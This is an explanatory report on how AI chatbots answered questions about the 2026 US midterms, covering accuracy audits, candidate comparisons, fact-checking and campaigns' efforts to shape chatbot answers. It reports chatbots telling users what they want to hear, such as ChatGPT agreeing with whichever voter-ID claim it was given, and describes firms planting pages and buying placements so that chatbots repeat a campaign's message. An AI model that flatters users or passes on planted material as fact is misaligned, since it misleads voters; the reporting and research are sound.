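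ChatGPT may also have relied on such sites because it couldn't access a better one, Ballotpedia, which has a staff of about 90. Two researchers who had led analytics for Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign discovered that Ballotpedia was blocking ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Leslie Graves, blamed faulty security settings, and Ballotpedia lifted the block in October. In the Post's second round of tests, soon after the reporters had shared their results with OpenAI, ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief in only 4% of answers. OpenAI says it acts on problems brought to its attention, but the end of Ballotpedia's block at about the same time may also have contributed to the drop. Claude, by contrast, relied on established nonprofit guides in the first round but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. Anthropic did not explain the change.

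### The companies' replies and the disclaimers

Amazon responded most drastically. It told the Post that it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's ability to create voter guides. It also said Alexa is designed to draw on established sources such as the Associated Press and Ballotpedia, not on AI-generated databases. The pause stops the wrong answers, but it also takes guides away from users who would have received correct ones.

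Google said its systems automatically check AI Mode's claims against trusted data, but that check failed in Maryland on a retirement announced months earlier. Google also runs its own address lookup service, which AI Mode could presumably use wherever election officials have supplied the data. Microsoft was looking into the results, and Perplexity declined to comment. Anthropic pointed to its testing and safeguards. Both Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works, but Schaul and Duncan note that these partnerships did not prevent significant errors.

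Most of the guides came with a warning that they might contain mistakes, or with advice to check the ballot on a state website. This note was usually much less prominent than the guide, often appearing below hundreds of words of confident detail. Readers also can't tell from a general warning which line is wrong. West thinks disclaimers are of limited use because people looking for voting information don't go on to official sources: "They will claim something's true because they Googled it, or a chatbot told them." He thinks more highly of the separate link that ChatGPT and Claude place under many election answers, which takes users to a partner's website where they can look up verified information.

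## How accurate chatbots are on registration, deadlines and polling places

A question about how to vote usually has one correct answer, which an election office has published. Chatbots still get some of these questions wrong because the answer depends on the state and year, and the web has many answers for other states and earlier years.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six AI models on how Arizona voters can "cure" a mail ballot, which means confirming a signature that doesn't match the one on file. Every model except Google's Gemini gave an outdated deadline at least once. Voters used to have five business days after an election that included a federal office, but a temporary law changed this to five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the midterms, the old rule would have given voters until Tuesday 10 November, two days after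 the actual deadline of Sunday 8 November.

A page with Arizona's old signature deadline can look just like a correct one and will match a search equally well. It may be on an official website, use the same terms and have no date. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to look for outdated pages and PDFs still on their sites. Courts can also change a rule without anyone updating the guides that explain it. In Pennsylvania, a 2025 ruling established that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope can't by itself disqualify a mail ballot. All six models missed this in English, Spanish or both.

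The Brennan Center for Justice tested chatbots on election conspiracy theories and found broken links in their answers. Lawrence Norden of the center told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that many of these links led to federal pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

Models do even worse when they don't search the web. In the test by de la Fuente and colleagues, the answers without citations probably came from memory. Only a third of them were complete and accurate, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were.

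### Which mistakes can cost a vote

An incomplete answer is correct but leaves out something the voter needs. It might list the accepted forms of identification without mentioning that a voter who has none can cast a provisional ballot, which officials set aside until they have checked whether it should count. An outdated answer was correct for an earlier election. Other answers were never correct, such as two in which Meta's model, Muse Spark, gave Election Day as 4 November.

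Answers in the same category can do different amounts of harm. Minnesota used to require the witness for an absentee ballot to be a notary or a registered voter in the state, but since 2024 any adult US citizen has qualified. A voter who follows the old rule goes to some unnecessary trouble but still casts a valid ballot. The old Arizona deadline is just as outdated, but a voter who relies on it may arrive two days late and lose their vote.

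An answer that makes a rule sound looser than it is can directly cause someone to lose their vote. De la Fuente and colleagues found answers from several models suggesting that anyone could return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. An answer that makes a rule sound stricter mostly wastes time, unless it convinces people that they are too late or ineligible. Leaving out a deadline can do as much damage as a false statement.

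### The tests of 2024

In the best-known early test, in January 2024, more than 40 election officials and AI experts asked each of five models 26 questions and rated the 130 answers. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that a majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 38% incomplete and 40% harmful.

All five models gave wrong answers about how to register in Nevada. Four gave a registration deadline weeks before the election, although the state had allowed people to register on Election Day since 2019. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, who took part in the test, said that anyone who asked a chatbot close to the election "would have never voted".

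The chatbots had particular trouble with polling places. When asked where to vote in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini replied that the ZIP code had no voting precinct. For a ZIP code in Phoenix, it gave a long list of outdated addresses, many outside the area. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best on these questions because it linked to official websites instead of listing polling places.

In September 2024, *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024) tested five chatbots on voting with a disability. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which published the study, reported that more than a third of the answers included false information and a quarter could discourage or prevent someone from voting.

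### Three audits from 2026

The companies have since replaced all of these models, and most chatbots now search the web. Three groups published new tests of voting logistics before the midterms. States United tested ChatGPT and the AI answers in Google Search. De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested six models in ten states. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. NPR reported the firm's October results on the eve of the vote, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises them.

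| Test | Dates | Systems | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 8.2% for ChatGPT, 6.9% for Google AI |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT, Google AI | 0% for both |
| de la Fuente and colleagues | June 2026 | Models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |
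| Dewey Square Group, via Bot Mutiny | October 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, Google AI Mode, Google AI Overviews | 13.9% |

The studies asked different questions, so the table doesn't show that chatbots got worse during 2026. States United asked basic questions, such as when the primary was and how to register. More than half of the questions from de la Fuente and colleagues were about a state's unusual or recently changed rules, and they chose the ten states partly because the rules there were changing or in dispute. Their 12% is therefore a rate for difficult cases, and a voter with a simple question would probably do better.

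Some of the answers behind the second round's 0% error rate were too short to contain a wrong deadline. Around 2 February, partway through the round, Google AI began replacing its written answers to election questions with lists of links. At least 79 of the round's 402 answers were of this kind, with only nine words of text each, leaving at most 323 written answers. When a test finds no errors in *n* independent answers, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level, which here is 3/323, or roughly 1%. This is still far below the first round's 7–8%, so the improvement is probably real, although States United also dropped three of the six states and added new questions.

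States United was more concerned about what the correct answers left out. Someone who asked how to register might get accurate instructions but no mention of the state website where they could do it. ChatGPT mentioned a state election site in 39.4% of its answers. It did so in 88.2% of answers about the nearest polling place, which it couldn't identify without the user's address, but in only 33.6% of answers to other questions.

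Google AI's written answers mentioned a state site 55.6% of the time. Its lists of links never mentioned one in the text, but they gave voters an average of 9.6 links, compared with 3.7 in the written answers. When States United asked Google AI why the format had changed, it replied that the reasons included accuracy and making AI search easier to monetise. The study treats this as an acknowledgment of commercial motives, but a chatbot's account of its maker's decisions is weak evidence because it may be just a plausible guess.

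Lists of candidates were the least complete. ChatGPT left out declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, mostly because of Arizona, where at least nine people were running and others could still file. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that voters who see only the Republican and the Democrat may think nobody else is running.

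### Difficult questions and answers in Spanish

De la Fuente and colleagues asked 15 questions about voting in each of the ten states, in English and in Spanish, and compared the responses with answers they had compiled from official sources. In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong.

They conclude that the outdated and wrong answers, 12% in total, could seriously mislead a voter. But they define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. Some of the 16% of answers that were incomplete could therefore also seriously mislead a voter, although others left out only a useful detail.

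OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64%, scored between 61% and 66%. Government pages made up 95% of citations from GPT-5.5 but only 38% from Gemini, the two most accurate models, so reliance on official sources doesn't explain the differences in accuracy. The researchers asked each model each question only once per language, and a model can answer differently the next time, so small gaps between models mean little.

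The answers also depend on how a voter phrases the question. Utah asks voters to write four digits from an identity document on their mail ballots, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them if the signature matched. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers explained the signature check. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and only 4 of those explained what happens if they are missing. Voters who don't already know to ask about an obscure rule often don't find out that it exists.

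The share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Nearly two-thirds of this drop came from incomplete answers, even though the Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation caused some of the problems, such as confusing polling places with county election offices. GPT-5.5 lost only 7 points in Spanish, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse Spark each lost more than 20.

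### Why Claude's error rate is in dispute

Dewey Square's study, the closest to the election, found that 13.9% of the chatbots' answers on voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated. It estimated that 5.9% of all answers, fewer than half of the faulty ones, could mislead a voter into a serious mistake, such as missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If the study collected the same number of answers from each of the seven chatbots, an average of about 7% of the other four's answers must have been wrong or outdated. Claude once gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, which could cause a voter to register too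 late.

The study also covered questions about the campaigns. When researchers repeated opponents' criticisms of a candidate, the chatbots generally used less trustworthy sources, including sites flagged by Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets. When asked who was winning a race, all the chatbots commonly cited prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people bet on the result.

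Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because part of the research used an API, which lets other programs send questions to a model without going through the public app. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

Companies have objected to API tests before. In 2024, Meta told Proof News that using APIs made the test "meaningless" because the model tested was meant for developers and most answers from Meta's public chatbot directed people to official sources. Google also said its API might perform differently from its chatbot.

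The objection has some merit, because an API test may leave out things an app can add, such as the company's standing instructions, content filters, election notices and the user's history. But developers also build their own apps on these APIs, so voters may unknowingly use a model without those safeguards. Models also don't necessarily score better when tested in the public app. De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of their six models through APIs with web search turned on, but had to test Muse Spark by hand in Meta's own chatbot, and it scored lowest in English. Because this compares different models, it doesn't show how an app changes the accuracy of a given model.

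Both sides could be right about Claude. On Claude.ai, questions about registration, polling places, election dates or ballots bring up a banner that links to official information. Anthropic told Proof News in 2024 that this notice didn't appear through the API. The banner is separate from Claude's answer, so Claude could give the same wrong deadline on the website and through the API, but a web user would also see a link to the right one. The nonprofit's comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily check whether it accounted for the banner.

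In June, De la Fuente and colleagues also found Claude well behind ChatGPT's model, which makes the October ranking more credible. However, they tested both models through the API, so their results can't settle Anthropic's objection. Settling it would require asking the same questions through the API and on the website on the same day, and publishing both sets of answers.

Microsoft's Copilot had the second-highest of the three error rates that NPR reported. Microsoft told NPR that it had improved how Copilot responds to election questions.

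### Official data in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic both turned to the nonprofit Democracy Works for election information. Democracy Works (2026) announced its partnership with OpenAI on 27 May and said its data service covers upcoming elections, from federal contests down to school boards, in jurisdictions of more than 5,000 people. The service includes polling places, ballot information and identification requirements. Staff watch for changes so that voters can quickly get the new location if an emergency closes a polling place on Election Day.

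The two companies use the information differently. ChatGPT includes it in its answers, with links to official sources. This can prevent the error de la Fuente and colleagues often found, because the model receives the current rule instead of having to pick the right year's page from search results. The model still has to apply the rule correctly to the voter's situation, and the data may not cover local elections in the smallest towns. OpenAI says the feature works across languages, which could help Spanish speakers in particular.

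Claude's banner instead sends users to TurboVote. Anthropic first introduced such banners in 2024. Alex Sanderford, who worked on safety there, told Proof News that the company didn't train its model often enough to provide real-time information about specific elections. States United recommends banners to other companies because they work even when the chatbot's answer is wrong, though a voter still has to click on them.

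Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that companies can help most by linking directly to the most important sources, such as the website where a person can register. ChatGPT's links and Claude's banner partly do this.

The choice of supplier has also drawn political criticism. The Daily Wire's *AI Giants Turn To George Soros Funded Nonprofit For Election Information* objects that Democracy Works overemphasizes impeachment in its description of Congress. The conservative outlet expects Democrats to use impeachment to get out the vote. The sentence it quotes correctly lists impeachment trials among a senator's responsibilities. The complaint isn't about wrong dates or polling places, but it could still make some conservatives less willing to trust the information.

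OpenAI announced that its integration was live on 20 October, two weeks before the election. That left time to help people find a polling place, but registration had already closed in states such as Texas that set the deadline 30 days before a federal election, the earliest federal law allows.

It is unclear how much the official data improved ChatGPT's answers. States United finished testing in February. De la Fuente and colleagues finished in June and note that their results may not fully reflect improvements from the partnerships. Dewey Square's October figures may combine answers from before and after the launch. There appears to be no published test of voting logistics that clearly started after 20 October.

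## How well chatbots compare candidates and check political claims

Readers can't check a chatbot's comparison of two candidates against an official answer, as they can when an election office publishes the deadline for returning a mail ballot. They have to look at which issues the chatbot chose, where it got each entry and what it left blank.

Lisa Veldran had Gemini make a table of the candidates for governor of Wisconsin. Such a table is fair only if it covers the same issues for everyone and the evidence for each entry is about equally good. If one candidate's position comes from a vote in the legislature and a rival's comes from an opponent's advertisement, the table can mislead even if every entry is accurate. A cell should be left empty if the search finds nothing for it.

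Checking a claim is a narrower task than comparing candidates. The chatbot has to work out exactly what someone claimed, since "she voted to cut Medicaid" may be true of one bill and false of another. It then has to find a source that can settle the question, such as the official vote record, and link to a page that contains the evidence. A correct verdict can come with a dead link, and a chatbot can also misread a page that does contain the evidence.

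### Forum AI's 90%

In May 2026, the startup Forum AI published a test of how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok handle the news. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, the chatbots gave 12,542 answers to 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy, healthcare, education and everyday consumer matters. *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in The Star, reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error, and for Grok the figure was nearly 52%.

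An answer counted towards the 90% if it had any one of the three faults. The combined rate therefore can't be lower than the rate for the most common fault, and it can be much higher if different answers have different faults:

highest single rate ≤ share with any fault ≤ sum of the three rates.

Across all topics, about 30% of answers contained a factual error, almost a quarter failed the neutrality test and about 15% cited a news outlet controlled by a foreign state. Depending on how often these problems occurred in the same answers, between 30% and 70% of answers had at least one of them. For the election figure to be 90%, answers about elections must have been considerably more biased or worse sourced than the rest, or the source test must have covered more than state-controlled outlets. Forum AI also has doubts about commercial sources, such as retailers and investment banks, which appeared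 in over 45% of answers. Its announcement doesn't give separate bias and source rates for elections.

The published figures show that at least 54% of the election answers failed even though Forum AI detected no factual error in them. *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, an Anchor Change newsletter article by one of Forum AI's experts, therefore overstates the error rate when its headline adds that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time".

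The faults also differ in how much they harm voters. When asked what form of government the United States has, Claude cited Global Times, a tabloid run by the Chinese state. The source is strange, but the answer may have been correct. In another answer, Claude attributed two quotes about Democrats' campaign strategy to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR had attributed them to Adelita Grijalva. Crediting one person with another's views can ruin a comparison of candidates. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports that Forum AI found hundreds of wrongly attributed quotations and that Claude did worst.

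One test of neutrality used two prompts, one claiming that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both claims without endorsing either. On election questions in general, almost all the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while about three-quarters of Grok's leaned right.

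### Who judged the answers

Forum AI automated most of the judging. It asked former cabinet officials, economists, journalists and national security veterans from both parties what a good answer looks like, then adjusted a set of AI judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time. This made it possible to grade 12,542 answers. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an earlier study by European public broadcasters and their partners, used professional journalists to assess answers instead.

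Counting an answer as flawed if it fails any of the three tests also adds up the judges' mistakes. If each test wrongly failed 14% of faultless answers, independently of the other two, only 64% of faultless answers (0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86) would pass all three, and 36% would count as flawed. The real effect is probably smaller. ChatGPT failed the accuracy test on only about 9% of its answers, so the judges can't have wrongly failed more than that share on accuracy. Some of the judges' disagreements with the experts must also have been faults the judges missed, which would make the published rates too low.

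ChatGPT made at least one factual error in 9% of its answers, compared with 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Claude had the best average score for source quality, and its error rate may be high because its answers contained more statements. If 2% of statements are wrong, an answer with five of them has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 25 has about a 40% chance. Forum AI's announcement doesn't report how long the answers were, so the ranking may partly reflect length, although a single wrong statement can still mislead a voter who relies on it.

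Campbell Brown, Forum AI's chief executive and a former head of news partnerships at Meta, argues that outsiders have to evaluate chatbots because AI companies are "essentially grading their own homework". Forum AI sells its expertise in evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that evaluation is needed, though that doesn't make its numbers wrong. Anthropic asked to review the underlying data, and the other three companies didn't comment. The results are for models from the spring, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer ones by October.

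### Right verdicts with wrong details

In August, the Brennan Center for Justice published a study of election conspiracy theories that tested whether chatbots reject false claims, which is closer to what a voter wants from a fact check. Ahmed (2026) explains in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that he and his colleagues took claims about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens from the social media feeds of people who deny election results, and put them to six chatbots. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories and kept pressing when a chatbot disagreed.

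All six rejected the claims every time. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix that this surprised him because chatbots tend to agree with users. The chatbots flattered the supposed believers, often praising their patriotism, but still gave them the facts. Norden thinks this approach persuades suspicious people better than a blunt correction.

The supporting details were much worse. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had broken links or misleading citations, so about a sixth had both. When the researchers asked whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude rejected the idea and explained the safeguards that make it implausible. But it wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires.

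All of these answers reached the right conclusion, but a third would fail a test like Forum AI's on accuracy alone. The conclusion matters most to someone who only wants to know whether voting machines are rigged. But someone who already distrusts elections may dismiss the rest of an answer after clicking on a dead link or learning that the claim about observers is false. Norden accepts that such mistakes could undermine the chatbots' rebuttals.

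Two other tests support the encouraging part of this result. De la Fuente and colleagues included misleading claims in some of their English questions, and no model affirmed these claims more than 4% of the time. But Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini to 18%, which leaves voters who ask about a false claim thinking it might be true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) also found that chatbots did surprisingly well.

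Chatbots did badly at judging whether images were real. The Brennan Center's researchers used AI tools to make fake images of election fraud, then asked chatbots whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even about images they had generated themselves, and some credited the images to real photographers. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, reports that most still failed after a California law began requiring companies to put digital labels in AI-generated images, because they weren't checking for the labels. Gemini did check, and it improved. When it found no label, it correctly told the user that this didn't settle whether the image was authentic, since some AI tools don't add labels.

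### Why a new claim is harder to check

The theories the Brennan Center tested are years old. Journalists, courts and election officials have rejected them so often that a model's training text probably includes hundreds of rebuttals, and a web search brings up more. The chatbot can therefore repeat a conclusion others have already reached.

Suppose a post appears in October claiming that a county commission candidate failed to pay her property taxes. No fact-checker has looked into it, and the model's training text ends before the claim appeared. A search for her name and "property taxes" may return only the post and a few pages that copied it. The document that could settle the matter may be in a county database that the chatbot can't search, so it would have to do original reporting or say that it can't verify the claim. If it only summarises the search results, it will repeat the allegation,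 perhaps with several links that all lead back to the same post.

Forum AI's judges found factual errors in 26% of answers to questions whose answers don't change quickly and in 44% of answers about breaking news, according to Statement. Obscure local claims may be even harder to check because they get less coverage than breaking national news.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a test in which six chatbots answered 2,100 questions about same-day news. Many of the chatbots chose the right answer from a list over 90% of the time, but a voter asking about a rumour doesn't have a list of possible answers. The study also found that accuracy dropped sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong. Political rumours often contain this kind of error, such as the wrong date for a real vote or a real quote attributed to the wrong person.

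The closest test on candidates comes from Scotland, where the think tank Demos asked AI services about three real constituencies before an election. The newsletter Anchor Change reports that they gave misinformation, including invented scandals, in response to 34% of the questions. The newsletter suggests that the companies had prepared less carefully for Scotland than they would for the midterms. That explanation is more plausible for errors about voting rules than for errors about a candidate hardly anyone has written about.

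Norden is more hopeful, because most new election rumours reuse old themes. A new story about ballots mysteriously arriving after the polls close will be set in a different place, but the chatbot can explain how officials track ballots and why earlier stories were false. This background makes the new story less likely to be true, though it doesn't disprove it. There is no standard rebuttal to an allegation about one candidate's taxes, and knowing that other candidates paid theirs doesn't show whether she paid hers.

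The timing of a test matters for the same reason. When the British fact-checker Full Fact found chatbots repeating current false claims, Google objected that the test had used outdated models through a developer channel. Google said Gemini consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them on Gemini's website. More corrections may have been online by then, which could have made the second test easier.

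### Which articles a model uses

When a chatbot gives a poor answer, the tests so far can't show whether the search returned bad pages or the model chose badly among them. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, controlled the search results to study the model's choice alone.

His software runs an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as web search, and lets a researcher change one part of the system at a time. He asked five questions about the midterms, including whether fraud was likely to play a role and whether any recent stories might affect the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles in a shuffled order. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning publishers, as rated by AllSides. The tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. For the El-Sayed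 question, that article falsely attributed to him views about the 9/11 attacks.

Hagar gave three OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and let them open the full text. On average, the OpenAI models cited about three of the ten articles in an answer, while the Claude models cited about seven. This fits the idea that Claude puts more into its answers, though Hagar tested newer models than Forum AI did.

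Even with a balanced set of articles, all six models leaned left in the first three they cited. Hagar measured this as

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ articles counted,

where 0 is even and −1 means that every article leaned left. The scores ranged from −0.10 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. In an answer with three citations, −0.36 amounts to about one more left-leaning article than right-leaning ones.

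This isn't necessarily political bias, because the articles may not have been equally relevant, even though Hagar balanced the publishers. He took most of the articles from answers that real AI systems had given to the same questions in September. For three of the five questions, those answers cited too few right-leaning articles, so he found others himself, and they may have suited the questions less well. A left-leaning publisher can also print a neutral article about who is ahead in the Senate.

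The main experiment added a one-sentence note about the user, like the memories that some chatbots save from earlier conversations. When the note named a publisher the user liked, that publisher appeared among the first three citations in 33 to 39 more answers out of 100. A note saying the user was a Republican moved the balance to the right by about 0.12, while one saying the user was a Democrat moved it to the left by 0.035, too little to rule out chance. There was no clear effect from a note about a houseplant, or from notes saying the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that each lean strongly towards one party.

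Another note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. This note shifted citations to the right about as much as the Republican note did. It also raised the share of answers citing the false article by 6.3 percentage points on average, but nearly all of the clear evidence comes from Claude Opus 5.5, whose share rose from 24% to 54%. The OpenAI models never cited the false article.

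A model that cites seven of ten articles at random would include the false one 70% of the time, so even Opus 5.5 with the distrust note avoided it more often than chance. A chatbot answering a question about El-Sayed might also reasonably cite the false story to correct it rather than endorse it, and Hagar didn't measure how often that happened.

Only one of his questions was about a candidate, and none asked for a comparison, but the results still matter for anyone who asks for one. If the model's notes about the user affect which three articles it puts first, they can also affect the evidence behind each entry in the table, and the user may not remember that the notes exist.

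### Candidates with little coverage

Hagar's models had ten articles to choose from. For many down-ballot candidates, a search won't find nearly that many.

When information about a candidate's views is missing, a chatbot can say so, as ChatGPT did for Rachel Fetty Anderson's views on immigration. It can also repeat the campaign's own description, as BallotPal's chatbot does, guess based on the candidate's party, or use whatever else its search returns.

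Older tests suggest that chatbots too rarely declined to answer. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools generally gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading AI tools repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. It linked the rise to web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would previously have declined. Models have changed a great deal since then. The answer about Fetty Anderson shows that they can say when they lack information, but one answer doesn't show how often they do.

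Researchers call a topic with few reliable pages a data void. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) argues that propaganda fills such voids and that chatbots then treat it as fact. News organisations can unintentionally make the problem worse by blocking AI companies' programs from collecting their articles. Several have done so, often because of disputes over payment, and Anchor Change points out that this leaves chatbots with whatever isn't blocked. If the only newspaper that covers a county blocks these programs, a candidate who received decent coverage may still look unknown to a chatbot.

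This probably gives incumbents more space in an answer, because they have longer records. Their online presence can even keep them in answers after they stop running. Google's AI Mode, for example, named Steny Hoyer as a candidate months after he announced his retirement. A famous challenger gets some of the same advantage, so coverage matters more than holding office.

The candidate who gets more space in a chatbot's comparison doesn't always make the better impression, though. A long record includes unpopular votes and scandals, and a challenger's campaign website has none of these. A chatbot that sets a senator's twelve years of votes beside an opponent's list of promises may make the opponent look better. But a voter who sees three full paragraphs on one candidate and a thin one on the other might conclude that the second candidate isn't serious, or might blame the chatbot for the difference.

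The effect also depends on what the voter would have done otherwise. Someone who knows only the incumbent's name may vote for the incumbent out of familiarity, and a chatbot that finds the challenger's website gives that voter a reason to consider both. A voter who would have read a local paper's interviews with the two candidates is worse off with an answer that draws mostly on the incumbent's press coverage. Hagar's method could test whether the amount of coverage changes a chatbot's answer, by giving a model two articles about a candidate in some trials and ten in others, with the same facts in each set. Finding out whether a thinner answer loses the candidate votes would take an experiment with voters.

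## How campaigns and propagandists try to shape what chatbots say

Anyone who writes web pages that a chatbot is likely to find can influence its answers, especially when few other pages cover the same subject. A new page about a county commission candidate may be most of what a search returns, while one about a Senate race competes with thousands of others.

In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines recalls a candidate for a regional transit board in the Denver area whose race chatbots didn't recognise. They often told voters the position wasn't a real office. Haines is chief technology officer of Run for Something, which recruits young progressives to run for state and local office. The candidate arranged Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents so that the site would list the race, which would have helped them as much as him if it worked.

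### Generative engine optimisation

Generative engine optimisation (GEO), also called answer engine optimisation, means writing and placing material online so that chatbots use it in their answers. It grew out of search engine optimisation, which is meant to move a link higher in search results. A voter can see which search result leads to a campaign's website and decide whether to open it. A campaign using GEO wants its message in the chatbot's answer itself, where the voter may not notice that the campaign wrote it.

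The two practices overlap because chatbots run ordinary web searches. Haines explains in WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* that a page still has to rank well, but its content matters more because the chatbot combines several pages into one account. Chatbots rarely use paywalled news articles, even when they rank near the top of a Google search.

GEO also differs from advertising. An advertiser pays for a space, controls what appears in it and usually has to accept a label. A campaign that rewrites its website pays the chatbot's maker nothing and can't dictate the answer, and the voter sees no sponsor's name. Run for Something Action's *CampSight*, the web page for a GEO tool, tells campaigns that "It's not advertising." That is true of a candidate's own website but less true when a firm buys space on other websites for chatbots to find, because the voter may then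 read paid material with no sign that anyone paid for it.

### What campaigns are buying

Run for Something (2026) announced CampSight on 26 June. Every day, the tool asks ChatGPT, Google's AI and other systems the kinds of questions voters might ask, and records how they rank the candidates and which sources they cite. It then recommends changes to a campaign's website and other material. By the time of the announcement, CampSight had analysed more than 300,000 conversations with chatbots about campaigns, according to Run for Something. These appear to be CampSight's own test questions, not voters' private chats. CampSight asks its questions in a web browser because, according to its makers, models give meaningfully different answers through an API. Anthropic made the same point when it disputed Claude's error rate on voting logistics.

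*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, a Reuters story carried by the Jerusalem Post, describes a presentation that the Texas firm Visigent prepared for Mike Minogue, a Republican who was running for governor of Massachusetts. Visigent proposed creating hundreds of policy pages and citations, buying placements on websites that chatbots already cite, and revising the material until chatbots' answers reflected Minogue's platform. It aimed to make him "the recommendation inside the AI answer". His campaign didn't respond to Reuters, and there is no public evidence that it accepted the proposal. Visigent says it has six political campaigns as clients but won't name them. Firms in the industry charge from hundreds of dollars a month for basic monitoring to tens of thousands when they also provide consulting and buy media.

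Campaigns can use the same methods against an opponent. In May, the news site NOTUS reported that American Bridge 21st Century, a liberal group that researches Republican candidates' weaknesses, had begun publishing its work in a form that chatbots could easily find. Most of the strategists NOTUS interviewed, in both parties, had given chatbots little thought. A spokesperson for the Republicans' Senate campaign committee warned that any campaign that ignored chatbots risked falling behind.

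Chatbots sometimes use campaign material. Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant* reports that, in one state, AI-generated answers about economic policy cited an opponent's campaign advertisement as a factual source.

### How much control candidates have

The most detailed account of a candidate changing a chatbot's answers is about Dustin Lloyd, who was running in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature. *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by The Straits Times, reports that chatbots gave only basic facts about Lloyd and left out his focus on small businesses. When asked whom to support, one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of her focus on small businesses. On CampSight's advice, Lloyd published questions and answers about himself on his website,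 and the chatbot favoured him when asked again.

The changed recommendation is weak evidence by itself, because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. A chatbot that chose between two candidates at random would name the opponent the first time and Lloyd the second in a quarter of such tests (0.5 × 0.5), even if nobody edited a website. Haines told WTOP that his team had found a lot of "volatility and noise" in the answers. The later answers also connected Lloyd's personal history to his policy goals, as his new page did, which is stronger evidence.

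Clear pages also seem to help in larger races. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study of Georgia's Senate race, which found that the Democrat, Jon Ossoff, received more chatbot citations than his Republican opponent, Mike Collins, because his issue pages were readable and well annotated. Such pages can help voters too. A clear statement from Rachel Fetty Anderson might have filled the gap in ChatGPT's answer about her views on immigration. But a campaign's page gives the candidate's preferred version, which may be untrue even if it is well written.

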